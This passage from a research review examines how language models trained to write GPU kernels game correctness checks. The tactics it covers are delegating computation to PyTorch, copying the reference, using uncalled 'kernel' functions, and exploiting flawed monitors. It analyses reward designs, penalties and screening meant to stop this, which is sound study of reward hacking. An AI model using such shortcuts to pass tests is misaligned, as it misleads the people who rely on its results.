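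The code that Zhang and colleagues print from a Gemini 3 Flash submission contains no kernel. The task is a network of linear layers with a ReLU between them. The code stores each weight matrix in transposed form, then computes every layer with `x @ w + b` and `torch.relu`. The researchers present it as a counterproductive optimisation because it ran at about a quarter of the reference's speed and used 1.8 times the memory. By the definition used here, the printed code is also full delegation.

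The reference time affects how much such code can gain. Zhang and colleagues switch TF32 on for the reference, so a submission gains no advantage from calling cuBLAS with TF32. They acknowledge that this penalises models that "delegate operations to cuBLAS", and they intend it to.

GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the Level 2 tasks in this evaluation. Because the tests accept library operators, this score can be compared with the unchecked scores in the first table of this section, where DeepSeek-R1 had 79%. DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 14% when every core operator had to be in Triton. GPT-5.5's score would presumably fall too, but the amount can't be determined from the figures above.

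They also do not give the rate of delegation for any other model released in 2026, or for any model writing Ascend C. Stronger models could delegate less often or more often. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, and a model that can write a working kernel has less need to copy the reference. But a stronger model may also be better at judging when a library will beat its own kernel.

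Measuring the rate directly would require a record of every attempt, not just of each solved task. For each submission, researchers would record which operators the task required, which ones its kernels computed, and whether the output was correct. They could then calculate separate rates for full and partial delegation. Running the same tasks with a prompt that allows delegation and one that forbids it would distinguish models that delegate only when allowed from those that also do so when forbidden. With 1,000 independent attempts, a rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to be similar, so the real margin would be wider.

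## What happens when the checks become part of training

A model can learn to delegate from its training examples or from being rewarded for delegating. A check in the reward addresses only the second cause. Published training runs give some evidence on both causes, but only one of these runs changes the check and keeps everything else the same.

### Fine-tuned models and their base models

Woo and colleagues compared AutoTriton and KernelLLM, two models specialised in Triton, with the general models they were built from. Each model wrote ten submissions for each of the 100 Level 1 tasks. Both specialised models produced a larger share of functionally invalid code than their base models. Such code contains a Triton kernel but leaves the real computation to PyTorch, hardcodes its result or skips it. TritonRL, whose training reward included the linter and the judge, produced far less invalid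 code.

KernelLLM's developers used no reinforcement learning, so a reward cannot explain its result. They trained a Llama model on KernelBook, whose compiler-generated programs can call a library for the main operator. AutoTriton trained first on examples and then with a reward for correct outputs, so it could have learned the shortcut in either stage.

The paper's tables also give figures for AutoTriton's base model, Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, and for a version of that model trained with TritonRL's method. The table below shows the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts was suitable. Code counts as valid if it passes the marker rule, the linter and the judge, even if its output is wrong.

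| Model | Level 1, valid | Level 1, valid and correct | Level 2, valid | Level 2, valid and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning | 91 | 19 | 49 | 1 |
| AutoTriton | 97 | 57 | 11 | 1 |
| Seed-Coder with TritonRL's method | 99 | 61 | 86 | 17 |

On Level 2, AutoTriton's training cut the share of tasks with any valid code from 49% to 11%. TritonRL's method raised it to 86%, but the check may not account for most of the increase, because the method starts with about 60,000 examples from a stronger model. Results for Qwen3-8B, the base model that Woo and colleagues normally use, show the two stages separately, as percentages of valid submissions with one attempt per task.

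| Stage of training | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 7 |
| After examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 22 |
| After reinforcement learning with the check | 88 | 28 |
| After examples from GPT-OSS 120B instead | 43 | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning with the check | 69 | 49 |

Reinforcement learning with the check raised the valid share on Level 1 by 13 points in one case and 26 in the other. On Level 2 it raised the share by 6 and 8 points, but with only 100 tasks, these gains could be due to chance. The examples made a larger difference on Level 2.

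These runs used only Level 1 tasks for reinforcement learning. Adding Level 2 tasks did not help. Before reinforcement learning, the model that started from DeepSeek-R1's examples produced valid code for 55% of Level 2 tasks within ten attempts. Training on Level 1 tasks raised this to 63%, as did training on an even mixture of the two levels, while training on Level 2 tasks alone lowered it to 50%.

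Woo and colleagues suggest that successes on Level 2 were too rare to learn from. Their training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. If every attempt at a task earns zero, training favours neither a delegated solution nor a genuine kernel with a bug. This was probably common, because before reinforcement learning the model failed to produce an acceptable solution in ten attempts per task for 87% of KernelBench's Level 2 tasks.

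### The same model with and without the check

Unlike the paper on TritonRL, *Dr. Kernel* includes a training run without the check. The researchers started with Qwen3-8B-Base, fine-tuned on 8,000 five-turn conversations in which GPT-5 wrote and revised Triton kernels. They then ran reinforcement learning twice with the same settings, once with the check that records kernel launches and once without it. They scored both models on Level 2 with the check on.

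Without the check, the share of submissions that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch levelled off after about 50 training steps. With it, the share kept rising and ended higher.

This is the most direct evidence that the check matters, since nothing else changed. It does not prove that the unchecked model turned to copying, because the paper does not report how many of that model's submissions ran no kernel. A plateau can also have other causes, since progress stopped after about 200 steps when the researchers kept the check but replaced their training method with GRPO, a standard one.

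The paper does track shortcuts for its 14-billion-parameter model, which was trained with the launch check. On Level 2, the share of hacking cases fell from about 20% at the start of reinforcement learning to about 3% at the end, so the model was already using the shortcut before this training began. The 3% does not count copy kernels and other dummies, which pass the launch check. On Level 1, the finished model's share was 1.7%.

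### What the check left behind

When shortcuts were limited, the 8B model trained with the checks still showed lazy optimization, in which it wrote a genuine kernel for a trivial part of the computation and left the rest to PyTorch. The share of submissions at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast leveled off after about 100 training steps.

The researchers tested two explanations, starting with unstable training. One program generates the kernels and another updates the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The researchers therefore took the geometric mean of the ratio between these probabilities over each submission. They kept a submission only if this mean was between 0.999 and 1.001 and no single token's ratio was below 0.0001. This steadied training but did not raise the ceiling at the 1.2 threshold.

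Their second explanation was that the reward did not distinguish trivial kernels from useful ones. They changed it in two ways, both based on the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. Profiling-based rewards add that share to the reward for a correct submission:

```
R = C + C * speedup + C * share
```

Profiling-based rejection sampling removes most low-share submissions from the training data. The probability of keeping a submission is

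```
(share - 0.3) / 0.1,   limited to the range from 0 to 1
```

A submission with a share of 30% or less is never used for training, one at 35% has an even chance of being used, and one at 40% or more is always used. The next table applies both rules to versions of the running example, with invented speeds and shares.

| Submission | Speedup | Share | Old reward | New reward | Chance of being kept |
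|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom ReLU after the library's product | 1.02 | 3% | 2.02 | 2.05 | 0% |
| Kernels for a larger part of the layer | 1.10 | 35% | 2.10 | 2.45 | 50% |
| Complete but slow kernel | 0.50 | 100% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 100% |
| Complete and fast kernel | 1.20 | 100% | 2.20 | 3.20 | 100% |

*Dr. Kernel* argues that the speedup will dominate the new reward because the share cannot exceed 1. This is doubtful for submissions that run at close to PyTorch's speed, because their speedups differ by a few tenths while their shares can differ by almost 1. In the table, the complete kernel that takes twice as long as PyTorch now gets a higher reward than the custom ReLU. This may help early in training, since the model is rewarded for attempting the whole layer before it can write a fast kernel for it. However, the reward alone would not stop a model from settling on slow, complete kernels.

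Adding the two methods raised the share of submissions at the 1.2 threshold well above the earlier plateau. A hard cutoff, which kept everything with a share of at least 30% and dropped the rest, did worse than the default gradual cutoff but better than training with neither method.

The finished models' Level 2 results reflect all the reinforcement learning, not just these two methods. The last column is the second divided by the first.

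| Model | At least as fast as PyTorch | At least 1.2 times as fast | Share of successes that reach 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% | 64% |
| 8B after | 46.0% | 20.0% | 43% |
| 14B after | 49.2% | 25.6% | 52% |

Training more than tripled the 8B model's rate of substantial speedups, but its rate of small speedups grew faster, so a smaller share of its speedups were substantial than before. 20.6% of the model's submissions were at least as fast as a reference that `torch.compile` had already optimised, but only 0.8% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

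### Zero reward, judges and rubrics

Other projects build their checks into the reward differently. Baronio and colleagues' first attempts show why the size of the reward for a shortcut may hardly matter. The small models they used, including a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, often copied the PyTorch reference and failed to learn the task.

Their reward for a correct submission is 0.3 plus the speedup, so without a check a copy earns about 1.3. The training method subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one of 16 attempts is a copy and the rest fail:

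```
average = 0.081      standard deviation = 0.315

copy:       (1.3 - 0.081) / 0.315 = +3.87
failures:   (0.0 - 0.081) / 0.315 = -0.26   each
```

If the copy earned only 0.1, the average and the standard deviation would shrink in proportion, and the result would still be +3.87. A reduced reward therefore reinforces copying as strongly as a full one when nothing else succeeds. Giving the copy zero removes the effect. TritonRL and *Dr. Kernel* subtract an average without dividing by the standard deviation, so with their methods a smaller reward would reinforce copying less.

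Baronio and colleagues switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model, and gave zero reward to code that broke their rules. QwQ-32B still tried to delegate part of the work on Level 2, fusing simple operators and leaving convolutions in PyTorch, so they extended the ban to all of PyTorch's functional operators. The trained model, Kevin-32B, solved 82% of their test tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. They did not train QwQ-32B without the rules, so it is unknown how much the rules contributed to that gain.

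The rules also may not have changed what the model does outside training. Li and colleagues later found Kevin-32B keeping PyTorch's convolution and writing a kernel for the ReLU and the bias. A different prompt could explain this, but it suggests that a model does not necessarily keep following a restriction enforced in training.

At Makora, Tehrani and colleagues back the zero reward for unreachable kernels with the GPT-5 judge. A correct kernel earns

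```
R = sigmoid(1 + speedup - 1.8)
```

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the speedup is relative to PyTorch's compiler. A kernel as fast as the compiler's earns 0.55, and one at half that speed earns 0.43. A copy of the reference that got past the checks would earn a similar amount.

After training, GPT-5 produced correct kernels for 77.0% of tasks in one attempt, up from 43.7%. The share that beat the compiler rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. These gains come from the training as a whole, so they do not show how much the checks contributed.

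StitchCUDA's reward treats plain cheating and weak kernels differently. A language model scores each program from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: avoiding hacks, using advanced CUDA techniques, covering more of the operators, and following the instructions. Li and colleagues convert the total into a number between −0.5 and 0.5 and use it to scale the ordinary reward:

```
rubric = (total - 4) / 16 - 0.5

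R = correct * (1 - hack) * min((speedup + 0.3) * (1 + lambda * rubric), R_max)
```

`correct` and `hack` are 0 or 1, lambda sets the rubric's weight, and `R_max` is an upper limit. A major hack earns no reward, but a lazy but genuine kernel earns a reduced one so that the model can still learn from hard tasks.

For example, suppose two correct programs each have a speedup of 1.05 and lambda is 1. If the first replaces one minor operator and scores 7 points on the rubric, it receives a reward of 0.93. If the second covers the whole layer and scores 17, it receives 1.77. The rubric separates programs that a reward based only on speed would treat as equal, but it makes the reward depend on how a language model scores the quality of the engineering.

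Li and colleagues report an average speedup of 1.5 on Level 3, 1.72 times that of a competing multi-agent system. That comparison covers the planning and checking agents as well as the training, so it is weak evidence of the rubric's effect.

### Learning to satisfy the check

Each of these rewards is given for passing a check, not for writing the kernel itself. If the check is crude, a model can pass it with functions that are marked as kernels but never called, as happened with AutoTriton.

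A simple calculation shows how accurate a check has to be. Suppose that it misses a share m of delegated submissions, at random, and that *Dr. Kernel*'s original reward applies. A copy of the reference then earns 2m on average, while an honest attempt that succeeds with probability p and has a speedup of 1.2 earns 2.2p. Honest work pays better only if

```
m < 1.1 * p
```

To be good enough for training, a check should miss copies no more often than honest attempts succeed. It can miss half of all copies if honest attempts succeed half the time, but it has to catch about 99% if they succeed only 1% of the time. Misses are also seldom random. If the check always accepts copies disguised in a particular way, a model that finds that disguise gets the full reward every time, even if the check's average accuracy is high.

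Woo and colleagues and *Dr. Kernel* both measure shortcuts with the same check that decided the reward in training. A falling shortcut rate could therefore mean that the model writes more genuine kernels, or that it has switched to shortcuts that the check misses.

TritonRL shows some signs of real learning. Woo and colleagues print three of its fast kernels, and all three do the main computation in Triton. But the three were chosen for their speed, so they may not be typical. A better test would use a second check that played no part in training. For *Dr. Kernel*'s models, an LLM auditor could look for copy kernels and partial delegation in submissions from before and after training. If the launch record showed fewer shortcuts while the auditor found just as many, the model would have learned only to satisfy the check.

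### Penalties and screening

Experiments in 2025 on other coding tasks compared two ways to use a monitor, a program or model that flags suspected reward hacking. A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged attempt, so training pushes the model away from it. Screening leaves the flagged attempt out of the training update, so the model learns nothing from it. Penalties reduced hacking more than screening did. Inaccurate monitors reduced coding performance, and in some runs the model learned to exploit the monitor's flaws.

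None of those tasks involved kernels, so the effect sizes may not carry over. The finding about exploited flaws is the easiest to accept, since AutoTriton exploited the marker rule in much the same way. Inaccurate monitors could well do more harm in kernel training. On a task where one attempt in 50 works, wrongly rejecting that attempt leaves the model no success to learn from.

The comparison between penalties and screening is harder to apply. In kernel training, flagged submissions mostly earn zero, the same as a failed kernel. This works as a penalty when other attempts at the task succeed. When none do, it has no more effect than screening. A reward below zero would still separate the two. Suppose that four of 16 attempts delegate, the other 12 are honest failures, and training subtracts the average of the other attempts:

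```
                      delegation earns 0     delegation earns -1
delegated attempts            0                    -0.80   each
honest failures               0                    +0.27   each
```

With the negative reward, the model would learn to attempt a kernel even on tasks where it never succeeds. This could help on Level 2, where TritonRL's training stalled, but it would also reinforce any broken code that the monitor accepts as an attempt. Similarly, when Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding kernels for compiling or running, the model began to produce kernels that compiled but did not necessarily give the right output.
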